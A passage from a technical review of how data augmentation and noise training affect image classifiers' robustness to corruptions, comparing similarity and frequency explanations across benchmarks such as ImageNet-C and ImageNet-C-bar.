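2. Describe any operation t by the average change it makes to the features, f(t) = E[ g(t(x)) − g(x) ], taken over 100 pictures.
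3. Draw 100 random instances of the corruption and average their f values, which gives one point for the corruption as a whole.
4. Draw 100,000 random alterations from the augmentation scheme and compute f for each.
5. Take the distance from the corruption's point to the nearest of these alterations.

The minimal sample distance is the distance from a corruption to the nearest training alteration, rather than to the average one. An experiment motivated this choice. The researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the test error and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network needs only a few training examples close to the corruption, even if the rest of the mixture is unrelated.

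They then took nine common operations, five geometric and four on colour, and trained a classifier with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C for CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly). Subset size could explain part of this correlation, since larger subsets produce more varied pictures and so might come closer to every corruption and also make better classifiers for some unrelated reason. But it can't explain all of it, because single operations had specific effects. Solarising, which inverts the brightest pixels, brought schemes closer to impulse noise and hardly affected their distance to motion blur, while sideways shifts did the opposite.

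The measure works poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary pictures. It also requires a sample of the corruption, so a developer can't use it on a corruption nobody has thought of.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici proposed a different way to compare corruptions, using an overlap score based on how networks behave. Two corruptions overlap if networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. The score can show that a benchmark counts nearly the same corruption several times. It doesn't depend on the choice of feature space, but it measures how far robustness carries over without explaining why.

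### The benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that are far from it. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. They chose the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space, while keeping the new set about as hard as the old one for an ordinary network. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's performance. They called the result ImageNet-C-bar and also made a CIFAR-10 version.

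They tested seven methods on both benchmarks with a ResNet-50. AutoAugment applies simple operations, in a mixture that a search program tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. Patch Gaussian pastes patches of noise into pictures. DeepAugment distorts a picture by altering its representation inside a second network. The previous section describes stylised training and 3-by-3 adversarial noise. The gains in the table below are reductions in error compared with default training.

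| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
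| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gains less on the dissimilar corruptions in C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the ranking changes. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian is level with AugMix and far ahead of AutoAugment. On C-bar it is the weakest of the seven methods and keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps about three-fifths. Adversarial noise training goes from slightly ahead of AugMix to 1.5 points behind it. This comparison is less exact because the researchers used published models with other training settings for adversarial noise and both versions of DeepAugment.

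Mintun and colleagues checked whether C-bar is harder for any good network by testing five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, including a vision transformer. Three had a lower error on C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two were at most 1.1 points worse. This makes dissimilarity a much more likely explanation for the losses in the table.

The averages on C-bar still depend heavily on one or two corruptions. One of them, blue sample noise, scatters dark pixels over the picture. It looks similar to impulse noise to a person, but the distance measure placed the two far apart, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may have failed here. All seven methods reduce the error on blue sample noise, and adversarial noise training cuts it from 68.6 to 35.8%. If the average leaves out blue sample noise and a checkerboard pattern, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment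 lose almost all of their gains, with errors of 57.2% and 57.3% against 57.4% for default training. AugMix keeps a modest advantage, at 54.3%.

Stylised training is harder for the similarity account to explain. A photograph given the texture of a painting resembles none of the corruptions in either benchmark, yet the method loses two-thirds of its gain on C-bar. In line with the frequency account, Mintun and colleagues suggest that scrambling textures mostly helps against corruptions of fine detail, of which C-bar has fewer.

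### Spatial frequency

Any picture can be written as a sum of waves of brightness. Slow waves (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves (high frequencies) make up edges and texture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each clean picture from its corrupted version and measured how much each frequency contributed to the difference. Gaussian noise disturbs all frequencies equally, but photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise is stronger relative to the picture at high ones. Many kinds of blur change mainly the high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast change mainly the low ones.

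Averaging neighbouring pixels can remove noise but not fog. Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, a dark area next to a bright one. Noise that alternately adds and subtracts 0.1 turns them into 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7. A network that averages each pair recovers 0.2 and 0.8 exactly, so noise training rewards averaging. Fog that moves every pixel halfway towards white instead gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. This reduces the difference between the two areas from 0.6 to 0.3, and averaging does not restore it. Averaging also discards fine detail that might have helped the network recognise the object through the fog.

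Yin and colleagues found both effects when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise on every picture, at standard deviations between 0 and 0.1. Compared with an ordinary network, accuracy rose from 68 to 92% on shot noise but fell from 90 to 72% on fog and from 82 to 57% on contrast. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose from 77 to 83%, but the mCE, which they computed relative to the ordinary network and not to AlexNet, fell only from 100 to 98. The mCE averages ratios of error rates, so it gives much more weight than average accuracy does to losses like the one on fog, where the noise-trained network makes almost three times as many errors as the ordinary one.

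A correlation between frequency and accuracy could have other causes, so they also intervened on frequency directly. They trained networks whose input first passes through a filter. A low-pass filter removes fast waves, and a high-pass filter removes slow ones. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
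|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Frosted glass | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

For every corruption except JPEG compression, the low-pass filter changes accuracy in the same direction as noise training does, without any noise. The high-pass filter has the opposite effect, and on fog the network is more than seven points more accurate than the ordinary one. (On CIFAR-10, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on everything, though less on fog and contrast than on noise.) This is good evidence that reliance on particular frequencies causes part of the pattern.

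A finer test adds a wave of a single frequency to each picture, always at the same strength. The ordinary network is sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network withstands high frequencies far better but does somewhat worse on the lowest. A large loss on fog is avoidable, however. The loss was about ten points in this ImageNet experiment but only about two with Rusak and colleagues' recipe, which kept half of the training pictures clean.

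The frequency explanation is weaker for contrast than for fog. Reducing contrast to a fraction k of its original value replaces a picture x with m + k(x − m), where m is its mean brightness. The difference from the clean picture is

C(x) − x = −(1 − k)(x − m)

which is a fainter negative of the picture itself. The difference is concentrated at low frequencies only because photographs are, and every wave shrinks by the same proportion. There is a simpler possibility: a network that has learned to disregard faint fluctuations may also disregard a faint picture. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter cost 13 points on contrast and noise training cost 25, so both explanations may be partly right.

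Motion blur doesn't fit well either. It removes fine detail, so a network that no longer relies on fine detail should be more accurate on blurred images. But noise training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under motion blur from 81% to 77%.

Yin and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample to the idea that matching a corruption's frequency content is enough. They trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96 to 91% at the mildest and from 74 to 46% at the strongest, although the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but can't so easily do without low ones, because photographs carry most of their energy there. The experiment also shows that a spectrum leaves out much of what a corruption does,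 since fog lightens the picture and flattens its contrast, while random waves of the same strength add blotches.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a model's Fourier sensitivity from its gradient with respect to the input and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A pattern found in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 may therefore not reappear in a vision transformer.

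### What each account predicts

Results on brown noise, one of the corruptions in C-bar, fit the frequency account better than the idea that noise training helps against anything called noise. Brown noise is random, like Gaussian noise, but its energy lies mostly at low frequencies, so it forms smooth blotches instead of grain. Mintun and colleagues found that error on brown noise rose from 37.5% to 41.0% with adversarial noise training and to 38.9% with Patch Gaussian.

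Similarity better explains the results of another experiment by Yin and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks on every corruption in their benchmark except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 93% on shot noise, against 68% for the ordinary network, and 95% on defocus blur, against 85%. Both closely resemble corruptions in the training mixture, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Fog and brightness had no close match in the mixture, and training raised accuracy on fog only from 90.0 to 90.6% and lowered it on brightness from 94.9 to 94.1%. The ordinary network was already good at both, however, which left less to gain. Contrast is an exception, since accuracy rose by eight points although nothing in the mixture is obviously similar to it.

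Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed a similar test in 2018, but their training mixture included only one type of noise closely related to the left-out one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, most of the left-out corruptions were second-degree tests, with several related corruptions in the training mixture.

Before any test data exist, frequency is the more useful guide, because a developer can judge roughly whether a smeared lens or a dusty scanner affects fine detail or broad areas. Feature-space distance is more precise, but a developer can measure it only for corruptions they can already simulate.

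### Do broader mixtures solve the problem?

If robustness depends on having something similar in the training mixture, an obvious remedy is to train on many different things. The added variety seems to do little harm. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar augmentations raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which was tuned only for clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. It averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 83% for training with Gaussian noise, and was better than ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation.

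AugMix keeps more of its gain on C-bar than the noise methods do, but some of its ImageNet-C score comes from augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. Its blended shifts look like motion blur, and its solarising looks like impulse noise. On C-bar, it lowers the error on blue sample noise by 25 points, but it changes the error on sparkles and inverse sparkles by at most 0.3 points and raises the error on brown noise by 1.3 points.

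*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to this recipe. It uses AugMix's altered pictures and a similar consistency penalty, but it also blends random pairs of pictures and their labels, and adds noise to the pictures and to the network's hidden layers. Because the labels change, it isn't quite noise-mixture training. Its reported accuracy on ImageNet-C is more than four points above AugMix's. But NoisyMix shares AugMix's resemblances to the benchmark and adds new ones. Noise added to each pixel is close to the benchmark's Gaussian noise, and noise multiplied by each pixel's brightness is close to speckle and shot noise. So part of the extra gain is probably a second-degree result.

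*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) includes C-bar in its comparison. Its pipeline trains on a mixture of real pictures and pictures from an image generator, and repaints some of both in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Generated pictures tend to have good shapes but unrealistic textures, and the researchers hoped that repainting would hide them. The pipeline also uses TrivialAugment, which picks simple operations at random from the set that AutoAugment uses. Some versions also erase random patches and add patches of noise. The results below cover CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. "Standard" refers to the 15 usual corruptions and "dissimilar" to the C-bar set.

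| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | TinyImageNet, standard | TinyImageNet, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 84.3 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 91.7 | 86.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| NoisyMix | 92.4 | – | 40.9 | – |
| Stylised synthetic pipeline | 91.4 | 86.1 | 49.3 | 44.7 |
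| The same, with erasing and noise | 92.4 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 43.3 |

On CIFAR-10 the paintings and generated pictures add very little. TrivialAugment with erasing and noise does just as well on both sets with far less effort. The paper's headline figure of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C comes from the version with erasing and noise after a longer run of 600 passes through the data. NoisyMix reached 92.8% after equally long training. On the dissimilar set, the longer run scored 88.4%, five points below the headline figure but well above the 70.5% of ordinary training in the table, so much of the robustness carries over. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs in their comparisons, so differences of less than a point are hard to trust.

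On TinyImageNet the pipeline is clearly better, even on the dissimilar set, partly because more training data makes a better classifier overall. The generated pictures, which come from a generator trained on ImageNet, raise clean accuracy from 62 to 73% without any repainting. With a pretrained vision transformer, the pipeline raised clean accuracy by less than a point. It raised accuracy from 54.6 to 62.0% on TinyImageNet's standard corruptions and from 56.0 to 59.4% on the dissimilar ones, so again less than half of the gain carried over.

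The pipeline resembles the benchmark mostly because of TrivialAugment, whose operations include changes to brightness and contrast. Siedel and colleagues excluded the benchmark's own noise types from their noise patches, but other pixel noise is still similar to them. Repainting changes textures, so it should help most against damage to fine detail.

Adding more methods doesn't always help. Erasing and noise raised the pipeline's accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 on CIFAR-100-C, but lowered it by 0.8 on TinyImageNet-C. Mixup and CutMix, which combine two pictures and their labels, lowered accuracy on all three datasets. AugMix's consistency penalty lowered it on two of them, including by 2.9 points on TinyImageNet-C. Methods that work well separately can interfere with each other, and neither account explains why.

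Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, change the network instead of its training pictures. Early in training, their program measures how much the output of each filter in the first part of the network changes when a picture is corrupted. It keeps the most stable half of these filters, replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of that half, and then freezes them all. The researchers make the corrupted pictures for this step by altering contrast and adding pixel noise. Contrast is one of the benchmark's corruptions and pixel noise resembles three others, so these four are not fully unseen, even though the network never trains on them in the usual sense.

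The researchers' method lowers the mCE on ImageNet-C in all 28 combinations of convolutional architecture and training recipe they report for ImageNet. On C-bar it lowers the mCE in 16, raises it in ten and leaves it unchanged in two. With a standard ResNet-50, for example, the mCE falls from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 78.2 on C-bar. Adding the method to AugMix lowers the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raises it by 0.6 on C-bar. Some architectures, such as VGG19, gain more on the dissimilar corruptions of C-bar. Overall, the C-bar results cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' claim that the method doesn't overfit to specific corruptions, which they base on improvements across most individual ImageNet-C corruptions.

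Their detailed results also fit the frequency account in one architecture but not in another. In a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, the corruption error falls by about 10 points on Gaussian noise and by 26 on pixelation, but rises by almost 4 on fog. This looks much like the effect of noise training. In ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, the error falls by 6.5 points on fog and rises slightly on pixelation.

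Training on a wider range of alterations does help, probably by the same mechanism as a narrow mixture. It makes it more likely that at least one alteration resembles the corruption the model later encounters, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to a corruption that resembles none of them.

### Removing the overlap

C-bar keeps the augmentations fixed and changes the test. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, instead kept the test fixed, removed every augmentation that overlapped with it, and retrained a classifier for factory inspection. The classifier looks for products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as a box compartment with two pushpins instead of one. It learns from pictures of correct products and from copies that an image editor has altered to contain such mistakes.

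The test simulates changes in lighting and camera position. Each picture either stays unchanged, becomes 20, 40 or 60% darker, or shrinks by 5, 10 or 15% within its frame. The full training recipe includes brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges, so a good result with it would be weak evidence of robustness to unseen perturbations. Efe and Temizel therefore trained a second version that differed only in leaving out shrinking and all the lighting operations, which include contrast, tone and sharpening as well as brightness.

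The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen faulty product a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| AUROC (%) | Clean | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| Without overlapping augmentations | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.7 |

The overlapping augmentations add 1.6 points on the perturbed pictures and 1.7 on clean ones, so they make the classifier more accurate in general but no less sensitive to the perturbations. The drop from clean to perturbed pictures is just as small without them. Four established detectors that compare each product with pictures of normal ones lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points on the same test, but they differ from this classifier in too many ways for the comparison to explain its robustness.

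The retrained version was still trained on blur, noise and compression, which the researchers say may have contributed. But darkening and shrinking are a different kind of change, so this is a third-degree test relative to the augmentations. It may not be one relative to all the network's training data, because the network started from weights pretrained on a very large collection of images, which must have included dark pictures and small objects. Each version was trained once, on five types of product, and the researchers make no claim about real changes of lighting or camera position.

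## How much noise should the mixture hold, and what does it cost?

After choosing the types of perturbation, a developer must decide how strong the noise should be and what share of the training data should contain it. Too little noise does nothing, and too much makes the model worse on clean images. For weak noise, a short calculation shows why both happen.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

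The Taylor expansion in the first section showed that weak Gaussian noise adds σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives to the training loss. (That sum is the trace of the input Hessian, the table of all second derivatives with respect to the input.) Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this extra term does to a network. Write f(x) for the network's output, y for the correct value, and ½(f(x) − y)² for the loss. The second derivative with respect to pixel i is then

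(∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − y) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The first part is never negative, and it penalises a network whose output changes quickly when a pixel changes. The second part can have either sign, so a program that minimised the whole expression directly might push it down without limit. Bishop showed that the second part drops out at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output for an input x is the average correct value for such inputs, plus a correction of order σ². The errors f(x) − y therefore average out to almost nothing, which leaves

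(σ²/2) · E[ sum over pixels of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in the second part, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect the result because that part vanishes.) This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which fits the data while penalising functions that change too fast. Doubling σ quadruples the penalty, and in a mixture the share λ multiplies it.

For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, Bishop found a similar penalty, with each squared derivative divided by f(1 − f), where f is the network's output. If f is a probability computed by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, this penalty equals f(1 − f) times the squared slope of the score. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when the network gives a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it gives 99%, so the penalty falls mostly on images the network is unsure about.

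A linear model needs no approximation. If the output is w·x and the loss is the squared error without the ½, then

E[ (w·(x + δ) − y)² ] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

at any noise strength. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) gives this as a well-known result: linear regression with noisy inputs is the same as ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights.

### An example with two features

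Suppose a linear model tells dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1) using two features. One is the animal's overall shape, which is 1 for 90% of dogs and −1 for the other 10%, with the signs reversed for cats. The other is a faint texture, which is 0.1 for every dog and −0.1 for every cat. The texture is reliable without noise, but a little noise can flip its sign. The model computes w₁ · shape + w₂ · texture and predicts "dog" if the result is positive.

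Without noise, the best fit uses only the texture, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10. Noise adds σ²(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which heavily penalizes a weight of 10, so the best fit shifts weight to the shape. The last column of the table gives the accuracy when both features have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Training noise σ | Weight on shape | Weight on texture | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
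|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 84.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 5.91 | 100 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 2.68 | 90 | 91.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 90 | 90.0 |

With σ = 0.05, the model becomes seven points more accurate on noisy inputs and no less accurate on clean ones. Raising σ to 0.1 brings no further gain on noisy inputs and makes the model misclassify every clean picture with a misleading shape. The change happens at about σ = 0.07, where shape starts to outweigh texture. A real network has many features, so it would presumably lose clean accuracy more gradually.

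Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, analysed this kind of trade-off for linear models and a wide class of random alterations. Gaussian noise adds the same constant to the variance of the data in every direction, which matters most where the variance is small, as it is for the faint texture. Blanking out random pixels tends to even out the variances instead. Lin and colleagues found that augmentation often harms regression when the model has more parameters than training examples, because it biases the outputs. The bias does less harm in classification, where only the sign of the output matters. In the example, training with σ = 0.05 reduces the output for a dog with a misleading shape from 1 to 0.27, which is a poor estimate of y but still classifies the image as "dog".

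### The share of noisy pictures

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training pictures corrupted. They did this for Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur at three strengths each, and repeated every run ten times.

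Perturbing a small share of the training pictures gave most of the benefit. A network trained only on clean pictures was about 25% accurate when salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels. Adding such noise to 10 to 20% of the training pictures raised accuracy to about 91%, and larger shares added little. Under the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to above 80%. How much accuracy fell on clean pictures depended on the perturbation. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered it from about 92 to 91%, whereas for the two stronger blurs the researchers report a drop of around 20% as the share of blurred pictures grew.

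This early levelling-off doesn't fit the small-noise formula, in which a tenth of the noisy pictures should give a tenth of the penalty. Perhaps the network learns pictures with noise this strong as a second type of input, for which a few thousand examples are enough, and the noise no longer acts as a gentle penalty. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that the error on impulse noise rose only once they had reduced its share of a mixture almost to zero.

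Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested every network on the type and strength of perturbation in its own training data, so their 10% finding applies to seen perturbations. This design also makes their comparison of strengths hard to interpret. They conclude that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is too strong because the networks trained on it scored lower on noisy pictures, but those networks were also tested on the noisiest pictures.

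### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues put all the noise into about one epoch (a full pass through the data) in five, as the first section described. An abrupt switch to noise can destabilise training, because late in a run the gradients on clean pictures are small and those on noisy pictures may be many times larger. The program therefore rescales every noisy update:

noisy update = learning rate × 0.4 × (average clean gradient norm) × (direction of the noisy gradient)

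The clean norm comes from the most recent clean epoch, so each noisy step is 40% as long as a recent clean step. If clean steps stay about the same length, one noisy epoch in five contributes 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, of the total distance the parameters travel.

The researchers trained a WideResNet, another convolutional network, from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs. On ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 epochs and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) for 30. They averaged the results over five random seeds. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, so it is a fourth-degree test on the report's scale.

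| Error in % | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Without noise | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WideResNet, CIFAR-100** | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 | – |
| with Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 | – |
| with impulse noise | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 | – |
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | 25.8 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 63.2 |
| with Gaussian noise | 25.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 62.4 |
| with impulse noise | 25.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 61.8 |
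| **ViT, ImageNet** | 20.1 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 55.9 |
| with Gaussian noise | 19.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| with impulse noise | 20.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 54.7 |

The error fell in every column, including the clean one. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise reduced the error on the twelve corruptions outside the noise category by 3.9 points, and these corruptions account for about three-fifths of the total improvement. The clean gains are less certain. The 0.8-point gain on CIFAR-100 is only about twice the standard error of the difference, and the 0.3-point gain for the ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise could easily be chance, but most of the other combinations also improved, so a small real gain is likely. Some errors rose, though. With Cutout, Gaussian noise raised the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 61.6 to 62.5%, and impulse noise raised the ViT's clean error from 19.9 to 20.3%.

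AugMix lowers the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R far more than noise does. AugMix alone lowers it from 63.2% to 55.3%, and adding impulse noise brings it to 54.7%. The ViT's error is 48.6% with AugMix alone. Adding Gaussian noise leaves it unchanged, and adding impulse noise lowers it by 0.3 points.

If noise were only a penalty that pulls the network away from the best fit, its benefit on clean pictures would be surprising. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that the noisy epochs move the network out of poor solutions and the clean epochs then refine the better ones. An older explanation, which Bishop also gives, is that a penalty stops a flexible network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The two-feature example leaves out this benefit because its model uses the exact true distribution.

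### What more noise buys

The experiments on CIFAR-100 also show how the trade-off changes with the number of noisy epochs. The noise column below is calculated from the two averages Wiemann and colleagues report. All columns except the last are for training with Gaussian noise.

| Noisy epochs out of 100 (error in %) | Clean | Noise | Other corruptions | Clean, impulse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
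| 0 | 25.7 | 75 | 47.1 | 25.7 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 71 | 45.5 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 65 | 43.2 | 25.4 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 60 | 42.8 | 24.9 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 53 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 46 | 41.5 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 46 | 51.9 | 42.0 |

Raising the number of noisy epochs from 20 to 50 cuts the error on noise by about 15 points but the error on other corruptions by only 1.3, and it raises clean error by 3.3. A network trained with no clean epochs does much worse than an ordinary network on clean pictures, and also worse on the other corruptions. Half of the epochs can contain impulse noise without any loss of clean accuracy, so the loss depends on the type of noise as well as the amount.

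Longer noisy steps have a similar effect. If the program doesn't rescale the updates, Gaussian training raises clean error to 27.6%, while average error over all corruptions falls from 47.5% to 43.1%. Without the noise category, average error falls only from 43.2% to 41.8%. A developer who tuned these settings on the overall average would choose more noise than is useful against blur or fog.

The error on noise keeps falling up to about 50 noisy epochs, which suggests that 10% of noisy training is not a general optimum. The earlier plateau in the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10 might be due to its easier dataset, its full-length noisy updates, or its use of noisy pictures throughout training, which left the network no long clean stretches in which to forget them.

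It is unclear whether the alternation itself helps. Wiemann and colleagues compared it with six other schedules, including only noise, noise first, noise last and gradually fading noise, and it gave the best final accuracy on both clean and noisy pictures. But none of the six, as described, uses the obvious alternative of mixing clean and noisy pictures within each batch. Rusak and colleagues did this with half of every batch, and they also lost almost no clean accuracy. The tables in Wiemann and colleagues' paper are also slightly inconsistent with its text, because the headline results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100 match the row with ten noisy epochs, while the text describes a schedule with 20.

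### Doubts about the ImageNet scores and the theory

An error of 89.1% is very high for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and the definition of the metric can't explain it. Wiemann and colleagues call the figure an mCE, but the 15 error rates they print for this network average exactly 89.1%, so it is a plain average, not divided by AlexNet's errors. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues had a plain average error of 60.8% with nearly the same clean accuracy. Dividing by AlexNet's errors would widen the gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich's mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 suggests that AlexNet's average error is near 80%, so Wiemann and colleagues' network would do worse than AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

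The results by severity are even odder. At the mildest severity, where many of the changes are barely noticeable, the ResNet-50's error is already 82.6%, compared with 25.8% on clean pictures, and it reaches 94.7% at the strongest. A mismatch in how the program prepared the corrupted pictures seems a more likely cause than the corruptions themselves, though the published figures aren't enough to tell. If there was such a mismatch, the noise-trained networks may have improved partly by tolerating it. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence for the method because they look normal. The WideResNet's error without the noise category is 47.1%, close to the 46.2% that Siedel and colleagues found for an ordinary DenseNet on a similar set.

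A separate problem with the theory for impulse noise is that its first-order term, σ times the product of (½ − x) with the gradient of the loss, can be negative, as the first section noted, so minimising it need not shrink the gradient. For a single bright pixel with x = 0.9, a gradient of 2 gives −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 (times σ), and a gradient of 4 gives −1.6. Minimising this term alone would therefore favour a larger gradient whenever the gradient and ½ − x have opposite signs.

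Averaged over many draws, a picture with impulse noise is (1 − σ)x + σ/2, a washed-out version of the original. The first-order term measures how much the loss changes when the picture fades like this, so it favors a network that copes with low contrast. The second-order terms may still reduce the network's sensitivity, but the calculation keeps only some of them. It drops the terms that link pairs of pixels because they scale with σ² instead of σ, but at σ = 0.65, σ² is not much smaller than σ.

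The results also don't fully support the paper's claim that convolutional networks gain more from impulse noise and transformers gain more from Gaussian noise. The pattern holds on ImageNet for one network of each kind, but on CIFAR-100 the convolutional WideResNet gained more corruption robustness from Gaussian noise.

### Training on almost nothing but noise

In the two-feature example, the ratio of the shape weight to the texture weight approaches 8 to 1 as σ grows, matching the average dog's shape of 0.8 and texture of 0.1. With very strong noise, the linear model no longer uses the best combination of features and classifies a picture only by whether it resembles the average dog more than the average cat.

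Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, found that some neural networks end up doing the same. They trained fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). Each pixel in the training pictures had probability p of being replaced with a random value. The labels were correct and the test pictures were clean. Even at p = 0.8, when a person can hardly recognise anything, the networks were at least about 70% accurate on all three sets. Accuracy fell to the 10% of random guessing only as p approached 1.

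Their explanation is for extremely wide networks trained with squared loss. In theory, such a network bases its output on how similar the test picture is to each training picture. If the training pictures are pure noise, they are interchangeable, and on average no class has an advantage. When a small fraction 1 − p of the original pixels survives, each training picture gains a slight similarity to clean test pictures that resemble it. Adding up these small amounts over a class gives the score

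score for class i ≈ constant + a · (1 − p) · x·(mᵢ − m) + random error

where mᵢ is the average clean picture of the class, m is the average of all pictures, and a is the same for every class. The network chooses the class with the highest score, so it acts as a centroid classifier. Depth, activation function and type of noise affect the constants but not the rule.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues checked the formula on networks with 2,048 units per layer, fitting three numbers for each dataset. It closely matched the networks' average outputs at p = 0.97 and their accuracies from about p = 0.9 upwards. Below that, the networks learn more than the averages. The theory also gives the ratio of signal to random error, which is proportional to

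(1 − p)² × (number of pixels) × (training pictures per class)

Raising corruption from 90% to 97% divides the first factor by about 11, so a developer would need about 11 times as many pictures to compensate.

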